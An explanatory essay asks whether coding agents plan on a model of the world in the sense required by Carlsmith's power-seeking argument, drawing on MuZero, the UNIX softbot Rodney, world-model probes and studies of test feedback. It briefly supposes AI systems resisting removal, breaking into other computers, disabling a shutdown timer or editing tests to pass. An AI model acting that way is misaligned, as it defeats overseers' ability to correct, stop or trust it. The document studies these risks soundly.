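# Whether planning inside a software environment counts as planning on a model of the world

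## The power-seeking argument and how a coding agent works

The power-seeking argument is that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power over people if they plan and have objectives that differ from what their designers intended, and that the results could be catastrophic for humanity. The argument applies only to systems that meet certain conditions, including agentic planning, which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Coding agents, which are language models set up to write and repair software with little supervision, seem to make and execute plans routinely. They work with files, typed commands and automated tests, and people disagree on whether these make up a "world" in the sense the argument needs, or whether the agents are planning at all.

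### The argument and its need for planners

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. The argument covers the period up to 2070, although Carlsmith notes that the reasoning does not depend on that date.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith calls these APS systems.
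2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed APS systems do meet such inputs, and seek power with serious consequences (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
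5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5% in April 2021 and revised it to over 10% a year later.

Under the first premise, a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. Strategic awareness requires the models a system plans with to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. A system can have some of the premise's properties and lack others. Translating languages and classifying proteins, for instance, do not seem to Carlsmith to require planning or strategic awareness,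 at least at the levels of performance AI had reached when he wrote.

The power-seeking argument depends on AI systems planning because a system that anticipated how people would try to remove it, and worked to keep its position, would be harder to contain than other harmful technology. Plenty of technology does harm without planning, but people can usually notice and contain the damage before it threatens everyone. Carlsmith uses the comparison of a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stay where it is.

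The reason to expect such behaviour is the instrumental convergence hypothesis. Power, in the broad sense that includes money, computing capacity and continuing to operate, helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a flawed objective will tend to find that gaining power serves it. Carlsmith imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid whose flawed objectives lead it to send power only to town A during certain storms, leaving town B in the dark. The harm is limited, but the system becomes dangerous in the relevant way if it breaks into other computers to work out better routes to town A, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid. It needs no built-in desire for computers or survival to do this, only the ability to compare what happens with and without them.

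Planning matters to the argument because a planner compares the outcomes of its options. If a system never does this, the fact that power would be useful has no obvious way to affect what it does. Training can evidently also produce a tendency to acquire resources, when acquiring them helps earn reward. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek. The players learned to seize and lock down blocks and ramps, although the reward depended only on hiding and finding. It is unclear how much planning they did. A planner, however, could recognise the use of a resource that it had never had occasion to acquire before. Carlsmith considers versions of the argument that rely on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and finds the argument strongest when it relies on something like planning.

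Other versions of the argument depend on a similar condition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) reduces the argument to four steps: some systems become capable enough, some of these develop misaligned goals, some of those seek power, and the result is human disempowerment. One precondition is "goal-directedness", the consistent pursuit of goals over long periods. One of the six AI researchers Hadshar interviewed thought that the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. If that was the reason for the lack of examples in 2023, it matters a good deal whether later systems are goal-directed enough.

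In 2021, Carlsmith wrote that one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but that it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did any. GPT-3 on its own only produced text, while today's systems also run the code, check the results and try again.

### The coding agent's loop

A coding agent works on a repository, the folder that holds a program's files and usually a history of every change. It acts through a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and a program called a shell carries out the commands. Most repositories also contain a test suite, a collection of short programs that each run a piece of the code and check the result against what the developers expect. A failed test normally prints the expected and actual results. The repository, terminal and shell, together with any connected services, make up the agent's software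 environment.

A coding agent has two parts that are easy to confuse. One is a language model, which only takes in text and produces text. The other is an ordinary program around the model, often called the scaffold, which does everything else. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model in a loop that lets it use tools to read and write files, execute shell commands and run tests, until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition applies. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples.

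Commercial agents are large, and some of them are closed to inspection. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, therefore built a small open one, called Ark, to show the mechanism. Its central loop is 18 lines long. One turn of it goes like this:

1. The scaffold puts together a text that contains standing instructions, the task, and a record of what the agent has done so far.
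2. It sends this text to the language model. The model replies with a brief piece of reasoning and exactly one action, such as reading a named file or running the tests.
3. The scaffold carries out the action on the computer.
4. It adds the action and its output to the record, and the next turn begins with the longer record as input.

The loop ends when the model chooses the action "finish" or the agent reaches a maximum number of turns. Ark outputs its edits at the end as a list of changed lines, whereas many other agents edit the files as they go and test each change. Even so, Ark solved 8 of the 10 maintenance tasks that Valente set, using a small commercial model from OpenAI.

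The language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the scaffold has to send the relevant history again every time. Ark's record consists mainly of the tools used, their inputs and their outputs. If the model decides on a three-step repair in one turn, it can continue with that plan in the next only if the record contains some trace of it or the model works it out again. Planning is still possible, since a person with no memory could follow a plan by keeping good notes or by reaching the same sensible conclusion each time. But we can't simply point to a place in the machine where the plan is stored throughout the task.

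Not all scaffolds leave the choice of steps to the model. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, some use little more than a loop that retries until the tests pass, while others use Monte Carlo tree search, which branches out from several candidate edits and spends more effort on the branches that look promising. Many agents combine several techniques. People who ask whether "the agent" plans may therefore mean the language model, the scaffold or the two together, and the answer could differ for each.

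Coding agents now do substantial work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring the training of new models and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. But these success rates give little information about how the agents succeed, and Carlsmith's condition is partly about how they do so.

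### Prediction and habit

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the phrase "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and much else. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. The stricter sense that matters for planning covers only whatever in a system lets it predict how the state of an environment will change after an action.

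Such a prediction relates the current state, *s*, and an action the agent might take, *a*, to the next state, *s′*. Since the outcome may be uncertain, the prediction is usually written as a probability, p(*s′* | *s*, *a*), read as "the probability of *s′*, given *s* and *a*". In a software environment, the state includes the contents of every file, the installed packages and the running programs. An action might be an edit or a command. The agent sees only the parts of the state that its commands print out, so it must infer the rest.

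In Zhu's framework, a policy is a rule that goes from the agent's history and task to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. The definition doesn't mention consequences, so a system could learn an excellent policy by imitating experts and choose well without ever predicting what its choices will do. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast between someone who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco by thinking about which actions will get them there and someone who pulls a hand off a hot stove by reflex. Carlsmith adds that the line blurs quickly, because complex thinking consists of many simple steps, each of which might look like a reflex by itself.

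Planning-driven behaviour, then, is behaviour that results from comparing the predicted outcomes of options. An agent could also act from learned habit, where the situation calls up a response that worked in similar situations during training. Valente came across something that looks more like habit. The model inside Ark sometimes proposed changes to files that it had never read, and Valente had to add an instruction against it. An agent that chose its edits by predicting their effects on a particular file would, one might think, want to see the file first. (It might also have guessed the contents from the rest of the repository, so the behaviour is only a hint.)

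The distinction is harder to apply to language models than to most machines. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and some of the text they learn from records people working at terminals. When a model learns to predict the next command someone types, it is learning a policy, and when it learns to predict the command's output, it is learning a world model. Zhu makes the general point that one training objective can teach both, depending on what text the model is given and what text it must predict. A coding agent could therefore have a world model of software and make little use of it when choosing what to do.

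### A failing test

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a British company keeps its invoicing software in a repository. The software's date-parsing function reads 05/12/2026 as 12 May, but the company's customers mean 5 December. A developer has written a test that checks for the December date, and it fails. The developer gives a coding agent access to a shell, tells it to make the failing test pass, and sets a limit of 40 minutes, after which a separate program will shut the agent down.

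The agent runs the test and reads the error message. It opens the file with the date function, swaps the day and month, and reruns the test, which now passes. Then it runs the full test suite and finds that another test has broken, because the code that imports American orders relied on the old date format. It gives the function a setting for the date format, updates the import code to use it, and finishes with 25 minutes to spare.

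One can describe all of this as planning, since the agent had an objective, chose edits for their expected effects, and revised its approach when one effect turned out to be unwelcome. One can equally describe it as a series of practised responses. Swapped days and months are a very common fault, the broken import test is also familiar, and both have standard repairs. On the second description, the agent ran into the trouble with the American orders without foreseeing it. On either description, nothing the agent did required it to know what a company is, or what it would gain if the program that enforces the 40-minute limit stopped running.

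Does work like this count as planning on a model of the world, in the sense that Carlsmith's argument requires? One answer is that it does, because actions in a repository and a shell have predictable effects, and the agent chooses what to do by predicting them. Another is that it does not, because the agent reacts to each new output with a learned response and uses the tests to correct its mistakes, without using a model. A third is that the agent does plan on a model, but the model is too narrow for the argument, since a system can have a complete model of the effects of edits and commands without representing anything about power over people.

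## The view that any environment with predictable effects is world enough

The best argument for counting coding agents as planners comes from how Carlsmith explains his own condition. His explanation of "models of the world" is less demanding than the phrase sounds, and some of the systems he accepts can only play games. If those systems plan on a model of the world, it is hard to see why a program working in a repository could not.

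### What the condition asks for

Carlsmith has in mind human thinking such as working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. He describes the person as (a) using a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes, in order to (b) select actions whose outcomes rate highly on some set of criteria.

The model in part (a) has to be about causes. A coding agent's model would have to cover which edits make which tests pass, not only that well-kept repositories tend to have passing tests. Part (b) requires the agent to use this knowledge when it chooses what to do. A system could satisfy (a) and fail (b), like someone who knows what smoking does but lights a cigarette without thinking about it.

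People dispute whether even humans do (a) and (b), and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle the question. He requires only that humans do something close enough that we can, at least sometimes, predict their behaviour by assuming they do (a) and (b). He applies the same standard to machines, whatever algorithm they use and however they store information. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, summarising the report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), called this "a very broad definition" and noted that it doesn't require a literal planning algorithm.

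The coding agent in the invoicing example does well by this standard. Suppose a colleague of the developer has to guess what the agent will do, knowing only that it wants the date test to pass and understands what edits do. She would correctly guess that it will look for the date function and change the order of day and month, and that it would open a different file if the function were there. She would also be right to expect that, when the test for American orders breaks, the agent will look for a change that satisfies both tests.

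Successful prediction can't be enough, though, because we can also predict a thermostat's behavior by supposing that it wants the house at 19 degrees. Carlsmith rules out thermostats, along with bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills and robots that twitch at random. A forest fire brings about a certain kind of outcome fairly reliably, but nothing in it resembles using a model to pursue that outcome. He doesn't say exactly where he draws the line. One plausible reading is that describing a system as planning has to help us predict its behavior better than a simpler description would. We can predict everything the thermostat will do from the rule "it switches on below 19 degrees", but we couldn't predict what a coding agent will do in a repository we haven't seen from any rule that short.

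Carlsmith also lists things he does not assume, several of which would otherwise count against treating coding agents as planners. The system's objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or constant. It needn't have any standing objectives, since it can start planning when someone gives it a task and stop when the task is over, as coding agents do. It doesn't have to plan in all circumstances, modify itself or learn as it goes. Parts that don't plan can together make up a system that does, so a language model and a scaffold might jointly be a planner even if neither is one alone.

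He also doesn't require any particular range of actions, so a system that can only answer questions may count. The plans needn't be directed at the external environment either; a plan for dividing up the system's own computing effort would do. If a plan can count when it concerns nothing outside the system, it would be odd to reject a coding agent's plan because it concerns only files.

Carlsmith also doesn't assume that the system contains an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, or that it's useful to think of the system as maximising expected utility. Nor does he assume that we can easily tell whether a given system is planning. So the difficulty of finding a stored plan inside a coding agent isn't much evidence that it lacks one. We also can't infer from good results that an agent is planning.

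### The argument from MuZero

The systems that Carlsmith accepts as agentic planners include AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, three game-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind, and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. MuZero is the most useful of these for the present question because its model is so thin. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how it chooses a move:

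1. One learned function converts what the program has observed, such as the Go board or the screen of an Atari video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. A second function takes a hidden state and a move the program might make, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward. In symbols, *r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ), where *k* counts the imagined steps.
3. A third function takes each hidden state and estimates which moves look promising from there and how well the game will eventually turn out.
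4. A search procedure applies these functions over and over to explore sequences of imagined moves, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The program then favours the moves that the search explored most.

Steps 2 and 3 correspond to Carlsmith's part (a), and step 4 to part (b). But the hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real board. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero only to predict rewards, good moves and eventual results, and the hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to reconstruct what the program saw. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules.

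AlphaZero does have the rules, so it can compute exactly which position follows from a legal move. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the key difference between the two programs is the source of the model used in the search, not the search itself. Since Carlsmith accepts both, a system's model can evidently be learned or supplied from outside. The model can also leave out a great deal. As Carlsmith understood them, the self-driving cars of 2021 combined long-range route planning on a fairly impoverished model with short-term predictions of what other road users would do.

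If a Go board is enough of a world for this purpose, a repository should be too, since it is closer in several ways to the situations in which people make plans. Go has 361 points, fixed rules and nothing hidden from either player. In a repository, the agent sees only what it asks to see, can type any command, and may find that somebody else has changed the files in the meantime.

The argument shows that a system could have a suitable model of a repository, but not that coding agents have one. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods in an environment much richer than Go. Yet Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether AlphaStar does something close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on them. If he is right, a rich environment and skilful performance aren't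 enough to show that a coding agent does this either.

Researchers could measure what search contributed to MuZero's performance. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation, so that the program played the move its trained policy preferred, it still performed well on Atari games. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of searching during training. A simple coding agent has no separate search procedure to cut back, and in that respect it resembles AlphaStar more than MuZero. Only experiments on such models can show whether its language model predicts the effects of edits.

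A system that only writes plans does not count as planning. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model asked to complete the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan". However good the plan is, the model didn't write it in order to choose actions that would promote its own objectives. A coding agent that writes down a three-step repair and then carries it out does more, but it counts as planning only if it chose those steps for what they would achieve.

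### The repository as states and actions

Researchers who train coding agents routinely describe repositories in the same mathematical terms as games. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an environment in which each action changes a state that the agent can see only in part. The invoicing example fits this description.

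| Element | In software generally | In the invoicing example |
|---|---|---|
| State, *s* | Files, source code and running processes | The date function, the import code, both tests and the program that enforces the time limit |
| Action, *a* | A command, which may be an edit | Swapping day and month in the function |
| Transition, p(*s′* \| *s*, *a*) | How likely each new state is after the action | The function now reads 05/12/2026 as 5 December, and misreads American orders |
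| Observation | Printed output and error messages | "Passed" for one test and, later, "failed" for another |
| Criterion | 1 if the final code passes the tests, otherwise 0 | Whether the date test passes |

*SWE-Master* (2026), which also describes how to train such agents, divides their actions into navigating, editing and executing. Reading a file changes only what the agent knows, while an edit changes the code. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) distinguishes both from the messages in which an agent reasons, which do not change the environment. If the agent in the example compares two possible repairs in words, it does so in these messages, before making either repair.

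The transition matters most for Carlsmith's condition. A sufficiently good model of the repository would have predicted both effects of the swap. The agent found out about the American orders by running the tests, so either its model was incomplete or it didn't consult one. We can't tell which from the table, because the transition probabilities belong to the environment whether or not the agent has any estimate of them. Golubev and colleagues formally describe the agent as only a policy. They trained theirs by rewarding whole attempts that passed the tests, and raised its success rate on a standard set of repair tasks from 11% to 39% without giving it a separate model of transitions.

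Scaffolds that use tree search can get around this by trying actions in the environment itself, which, as Golubev and colleagues mention, can involve rolling it back between attempts. Such an agent can try the swap, see both results, undo it and try something else. The repository then plays the same role as the rules of Go do for AlphaZero. Since Carlsmith accepts AlphaZero, it is hard to object to this agent on the grounds that its predictions come from outside the language model.

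The effects of actions in software are predictable enough for all this, though not perfectly. When selecting training tasks, Golubev and colleagues ran the tests 50 times and discarded tasks whose results varied. The variation came mostly from calls to external services, which are outside the repository, and from rounding in arithmetic.

A software agent can sometimes change how its work is evaluated, whereas no legal move in Go changes how the score is counted. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) defines a software task by the state of the repository, a description of the problem and a means of evaluation, typically a test suite. But running the tests is also one of the agent's actions, and in the invoicing example the agent can edit the test files. It could make the date test pass by correcting the function or by changing the test to expect 12 May.

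Around 1992, researchers at the University of Washington built Rodney, a program that carried out tasks in the UNIX operating system. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) explains that Rodney, if told to find a file named "core-dump", might rename another file, such as the draft of a paper, to "core-dump". That would satisfy the request as stated, but it would be disastrous if the next step was to delete the file. The researchers therefore added a type of goal that Rodney had to achieve by looking, without changing what it was looking for, and another that required it to leave certain things unchanged. A planner needs such restrictions only if its environment contains whatever determines whether it has succeeded. This is common in ordinary life, where a student can get a better mark by studying or by altering the register. It also makes a repository a better example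 of a world than a Go board is.

### Is a repository really a world?

Some people will object that "the world" means the whole world, or at least the one that people live in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus developed this idea well before coding agents existed. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they distinguish a universe, a set of interrelated facts, from a world, an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that gives human activities their meaning. They describe the worlds of business and theatre as local versions of the single common-sense world that everyone shares. Around 1970, AI researchers had built programs for simplified domains such as a table of toy blocks, hoping to combine and extend them later. The Dreyfuses thought this hopeless: "Microworlds are not worlds but isolated meaningless domains."

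They were arguing against the idea that one could build everyday understanding out of such pieces, and they may well have been right about the programs they discussed. But a system can lack everyday understanding and still compare the outcomes of its options. Carlsmith doesn't use "world" in their sense, or he couldn't accept MuZero. He also has a separate condition, strategic awareness, for whether a system's models are broad enough to cover power over people. He would have much less need for that condition if "models of the world" already meant models of the whole human world. Someone who replies that he shouldn't have accepted MuZero is proposing to change the planning condition, and would need a reason other than the ordinary meaning of "world".

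A repository may not be a microworld even by the Dreyfuses' standards. The invoicing software exists because a company has customers, and 05/12/2026 is ambiguous only because the British and the Americans write dates differently. The repository therefore looks like part of the business world. The agent didn't have to know any of that, though, because the test specified the correct date. So the repository may belong to the human world even though an agent doesn't need a model of that world to make this particular repair.

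Another worry is that software is an artefact, something people made up, and so not a world in its own right. Oren Etzioni, who led the work on Rodney, faced a similar complaint after the roboticist Rodney Brooks urged the field to build physical robots. Etzioni (1993) replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that operating systems and databases were "real-world (albeit, software) domains". Etzioni and colleagues add that a simulated room only stands in for a room, whereas an operating system is the actual thing. If an agent deletes a file in it, someone has lost a file. Part of their motive was practical, since experiments with software are cheap, but the distinction doesn't depend on that. Being man-made doesn't rule software out either, since electrical grids and Go boards are also artefacts.

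Rodney is also a stronger precedent than MuZero in one way, because its environment was a shell much like the one a coding agent uses. Its designers described more than forty UNIX commands by what must be true before each one runs and what will be true, or what information Rodney will have, afterwards. Since no program could have a record of every file on every connected machine, Rodney could treat each statement about the environment as true, false or unknown. Etzioni and colleagues describe how Rodney combined commands into sequences that would achieve its goal, ran some of them to get missing information, and backtracked when a step failed. A user could tell it, for instance, to compress at midnight every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week. Rodney fits parts (a) and (b) almost exactly. Planning on a model of a software environment was therefore possible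 decades before coding agents appeared, although Rodney's designers wrote its model by hand and a language model has to learn whatever model it has.

### Carlsmith on existing agents

In 2021, Carlsmith thought the AI systems of the time lacked some combination of planning and strategic awareness. He has since become more willing to call AI systems planners. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he breaks the old condition into smaller ones and says that existing AI agents "already satisfy many of these prerequisites".

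In a footnote, Carlsmith says he thinks that existing agents can search over plans and choose between them, that planning drives their behaviour, that they are coherent enough to carry out what they have chosen, and that they care about outcomes, all "at least in weak forms". The claim that planning drives their behaviour matters most here, because an agent could be able to plan without acting because of a plan. Carlsmith still holds that a language model asked for a business plan isn't choosing its words by predicting their consequences, so he presumably thinks agents are different.

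He doesn't say in the footnote what that is, and his reasons in the main text concern where the technology is heading. Developers want systems that can "do this week-long coding project" or run a company, and such systems would need these properties. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, his 2024 post on the same conditions, likewise describes them as things developers will be looking for. This is a good reason to expect planners eventually, but weaker evidence that any particular agent is one, because developers could get some of the same performance from a system that works differently. His remark is best read as the considered opinion of the person who wrote the condition, which is strong evidence of what the condition means but weaker evidence of what happens inside a language model.

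Carlsmith finds two other prerequisites harder to judge in existing agents: whether they ever consider plans that involve seeking power against people's wishes, and whether they care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. In his example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from breaking into other computers, but may not have time. The agent in the invoicing example had 40 minutes and needed 15.

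Even an agent that met all of these conditions wouldn't necessarily seek power. On Carlsmith's account, it would also have to prefer its best power-seeking option to its best alternative, given the chance of success, what the attempt would require and how bad failure would be. An agent that can finish the repair with two ordinary edits has little to gain from seeking power.

The condition of agentic planning is therefore easy to meet, and we learn little about a system by finding that it does. AlphaGo meets it, and nobody worries about AlphaGo seizing power, because it models only the game of Go. If a coding agent meets it too, we have learned that the agent plans, as a chess program does. We have also lost one reason for reassurance, since we can no longer deny that a system is a planner just because it works only on files.

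## The view that coding agents react to feedback instead of planning on a model

Someone can accept that a repository is enough of a world to plan in and still doubt that coding agents plan there. Planning helps most when mistakes are hard to undo, and in a repository with a good test suite they are usually easy to catch and undo. The agent can make an edit, run the tests, read the error message and undo the edit if it was bad. By doing this often enough, it could repair a good deal of software while predicting very little. A repository offers many chances for trial and error, whereas Carlsmith describes planning as especially useful in complex, unfamiliar environments that offer few.

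Feedback alone can't explain how a coding agent repairs code, because something has to suggest the edits. The sceptic answers that the agent suggests them out of habit, having learned from a vast number of past repairs which edit usually goes with which error. Feedback and habit together might then explain all the behaviour that seemed to need a model.

### The world as its own model

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that most intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world can serve as its own model. Kirsh (1991) explained the argument in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* before replying to it. AI researchers had assumed that a robot should build a description of its surroundings and use it to work out what each action would do. Brooks thought this took a lot of computation, failed easily and was mostly unnecessary, because a robot can get the information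 it needs by looking at its surroundings.

Kirsh illustrates the idea with an insect that eats sugar and lives among slow predators. It has separate mechanisms for feeding, wandering, fleeing and stopping short, and each one switches on when the insect senses a particular cue. A built-in order of priority determines which mechanism takes effect. The insect never predicts what its actions will do, even though it seems to choose between several goals.

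A coding agent works in a similar loop. It takes one action, reads the output and takes another. It can reopen a file instead of remembering it, and the file is never out of date. An error message may prompt a standard repair much as an approaching obstacle makes the insect stop. One difference is that Brooks wanted to do without anything like concepts, while language models seem to have many of them, but his point about prediction doesn't depend on avoiding concepts.

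Kirsh thinks this way of acting works well for jigsaw puzzles. The pieces already on the table determine whether a new piece fits, and placing one piece correctly never spoils another. A player who can't decide between five similar pieces can try one in the gap and see whether it fits. Kirsh argues more generally that a creature can manage without looking ahead only if what it perceives is enough to steer it away from actions with irreversibly bad effects later.

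Trial and error is riskier in software than in a jigsaw, because a repair that works in one place can break something elsewhere, as the date repair did to the American orders. But the test suite detected the damage, and the agent could still change its edit. With enough tests and a way to undo edits, repairing software becomes more like doing a jigsaw.

Some evidence suggests that responding to feedback matters a great deal to coding agents' success. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines the records of coding agents that work through a terminal. Visible signs of an error appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to them far more consistently in the successful ones. We would expect this result if agents succeeded mainly by reacting to feedback, although an agent that plans would also do better if it paid attention to its mistakes.

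### The same repair by two routes

In the invoicing example, the finished work reveals little about how the agent arrived at it. Suppose first that the agent proceeds by trial and error. It swaps the day and month, runs the full test suite, sees that the swap breaks the import test, and only then adds the setting for the date format. It never considers what the swap would do to the rest of the program.

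Now suppose the agent forecasts. It sees the date test fail, but before editing anything it searches for all the code that calls the date function and finds the import code. It works out that a plain swap would change the date of an American order marked 03/04/2026 from 4 March to 3 April. So it adds the setting straight away, updates the import code, and runs the full suite once to check.

An agent that plans and one that only reacts to feedback can write identical patches. The order of their steps doesn't reliably show a developer which one planned, either. Checking what else uses a function before changing it is standard advice, so an agent could do it out of habit. An agent that does plan might also choose trial and error, because it expects running the tests to take ten seconds and thinking to take longer.

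Carlsmith warns against inferring planning from success at a task that seems to require it. His impression is that people have a poor record when they argue that an AI system must have some ability because humans use it for the same task. He mentions writing code, playing StarCraft, and squirrels burying nuts for the winter as cases where this reasoning could mislead us.

An agent that can plan may not be planning at a given moment, which is why *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists planning-driven behaviour separately from the ability to plan. If the developer asks the agent what swapping the day and month would do to American orders, a correct answer shows her that it can make the prediction, but not that it consulted any such prediction before it made the swap.

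Kirsh describes driving home mostly on autopilot, but thinking about what lies ahead when he has to choose between two roads. A coding agent might likewise act from habit for most of a task and make a forecast at one or two steps.

### What having a world model would take

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer criteria for having a world model that researchers could test by looking inside a system. They use tic-tac-toe to explain why performance alone isn't enough. A program could look up any sequence of moves in a table and report the resulting board. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, even though its predictions would be perfect.

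Their central requirement for a world model is that some simple function *g* can recover a simplified description of the world from the network's internal activity. If *w* is the state of the world, *φ*(*w*) is the description and *z* is the activity, this means *g*(*z*) = *φ*(*w*). In their example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner around a living room, and *φ*(*w*) is the robot's situation on a floor plan. In practice *g* is usually a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity to see whether they can read some fact from it.

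This would be too easy to satisfy by itself, so they add further tests:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function could recover the same description directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no simple function could recover it from the output either, which would suggest that the task had more or less forced the network to represent it.
- It is causal if what the network does depends on it.

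The causal test matters most for planning. Li and colleagues describe a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that unit's value, which showed that the network used the information. A model may also be local, meaning it works only for some kinds of input. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

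In the invoicing case, one might look for the language model's representation of the date that the function currently produces from 05/12/2026. A probe would have to recover that date more easily from the language model's activity than from the text of the file, and changing the represented date would have to change the agent's edit.

Meeting Li and colleagues' criteria would still not be enough for planning. They deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work, so their criteria cover the representation of a state, *s*, but not the prediction of the state that follows an action, p(*s′* | *s*, *a*). An agent could accurately represent what the date function does now without being able to predict what it would do after an edit. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, follow what they describe as the prevailing definition, which is more demanding because it includes the rules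 for how states change. They also mention research suggesting that some apparent world models in neural networks are collections of learned heuristics, and a sceptic would expect much the same of coding agents.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, raises another problem with relying on probes. He argues that researchers can decode facts about the world from a language model even if the model has only learned which words tend to go together. He tested this with static word embeddings, which don't process sentences but give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text. To represent a name of several words, he averaged the lists for those words.

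Barenholtz reran an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had decoded the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from the language model Llama-2. The averaged word embeddings accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in the places' coordinates, against about 88% for the version of Llama-2 he tested. A different set of static embeddings, with one list of numbers for each Wikipedia article, reached 79% and predicted the year people died about as well as Llama-2 did. Most of the language model's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. When Barenholtz trained the probes without places from one continent and then tested them on that continent, every method did worse than guessing the average location there.

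This could happen with code. Barenholtz found that places further east were closer to British spellings such as "organising". A repository full of British spellings is more likely to put the day before the month in dates. A probe might therefore appear to find a language model's representation of what the date function does, when it has found only an association between spelling and date formats.

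Barenholtz's argument removes one kind of evidence that coding agents have world models, but it doesn't show that they lack them. He doesn't draw that conclusion about language models either. His baseline doesn't cover experiments in which researchers change a language model's internal activity and observe the effect on its behaviour, and he didn't test code.

### How much trial and error explains

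If agents succeeded mainly by reacting to test results, they should do much worse without them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *To Run or Not to Run*, using 200 real bugs from public repositories. In one condition, the agents could run anything. In another, the researchers told them not to run the tests or the project's own scripts and left out the packages the project needed, so any attempts to do so failed.

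When two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, could not run code, the share of bugs they fixed fell by only 1.25 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Claude Code fixed 64% when it could run tests and 63% when it couldn't. Between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' attempts involved a single edit, whether or not they could run anything. Yet Lin and colleagues found an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents at work. Agents evidently run tests much more often than they need to, at least on bugs like these.

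OpenCode, running a small open model, looked most like a trial-and-error learner. It retried more often than the commercial agents and performed worst, fixing only 10% of the bugs with or without tests.

This is strong evidence against an account based on feedback alone, but much weaker evidence against habit. An agent that gets the repair right the first time may have predicted its effect, or it may have recognised the fault and produced the usual remedy. It may also have seen the repair during training, since the bugs come from public projects. Lin and colleagues tried to rule out having seen the repair by testing OpenCode, whose model finished training before the release of one of the two sets of bugs. But a bug can be public long before anyone includes it in a benchmark, and results from an agent that fixes 10% of the bugs reveal little about one that fixes 64%.

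Feedback also depends on someone choosing a good test, and agents often write their own. *ExecCritic* (2026) uses one agent to write tests and another to repair the code. Without these tests, the repairing agent fixed 61.2% of bugs. It fixed 57.3% with tests from a weaker model and 65.3% with tests from a stronger one. The world can serve as its own model only if the agent checks the right part of it, and a bad test checks the wrong part. Lin and colleagues found that between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the agents' own checks.

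This supports the reply that choosing an experiment already takes prediction. A date function can be edited in countless ways, and an agent that chose among them at random would still be trying edits when its 40 minutes ran out. To write a useful test, the agent has to know what a correct program would do. Running a command to see what happens can also be part of planning, as it was for Rodney, the UNIX program that Etzioni worked on.

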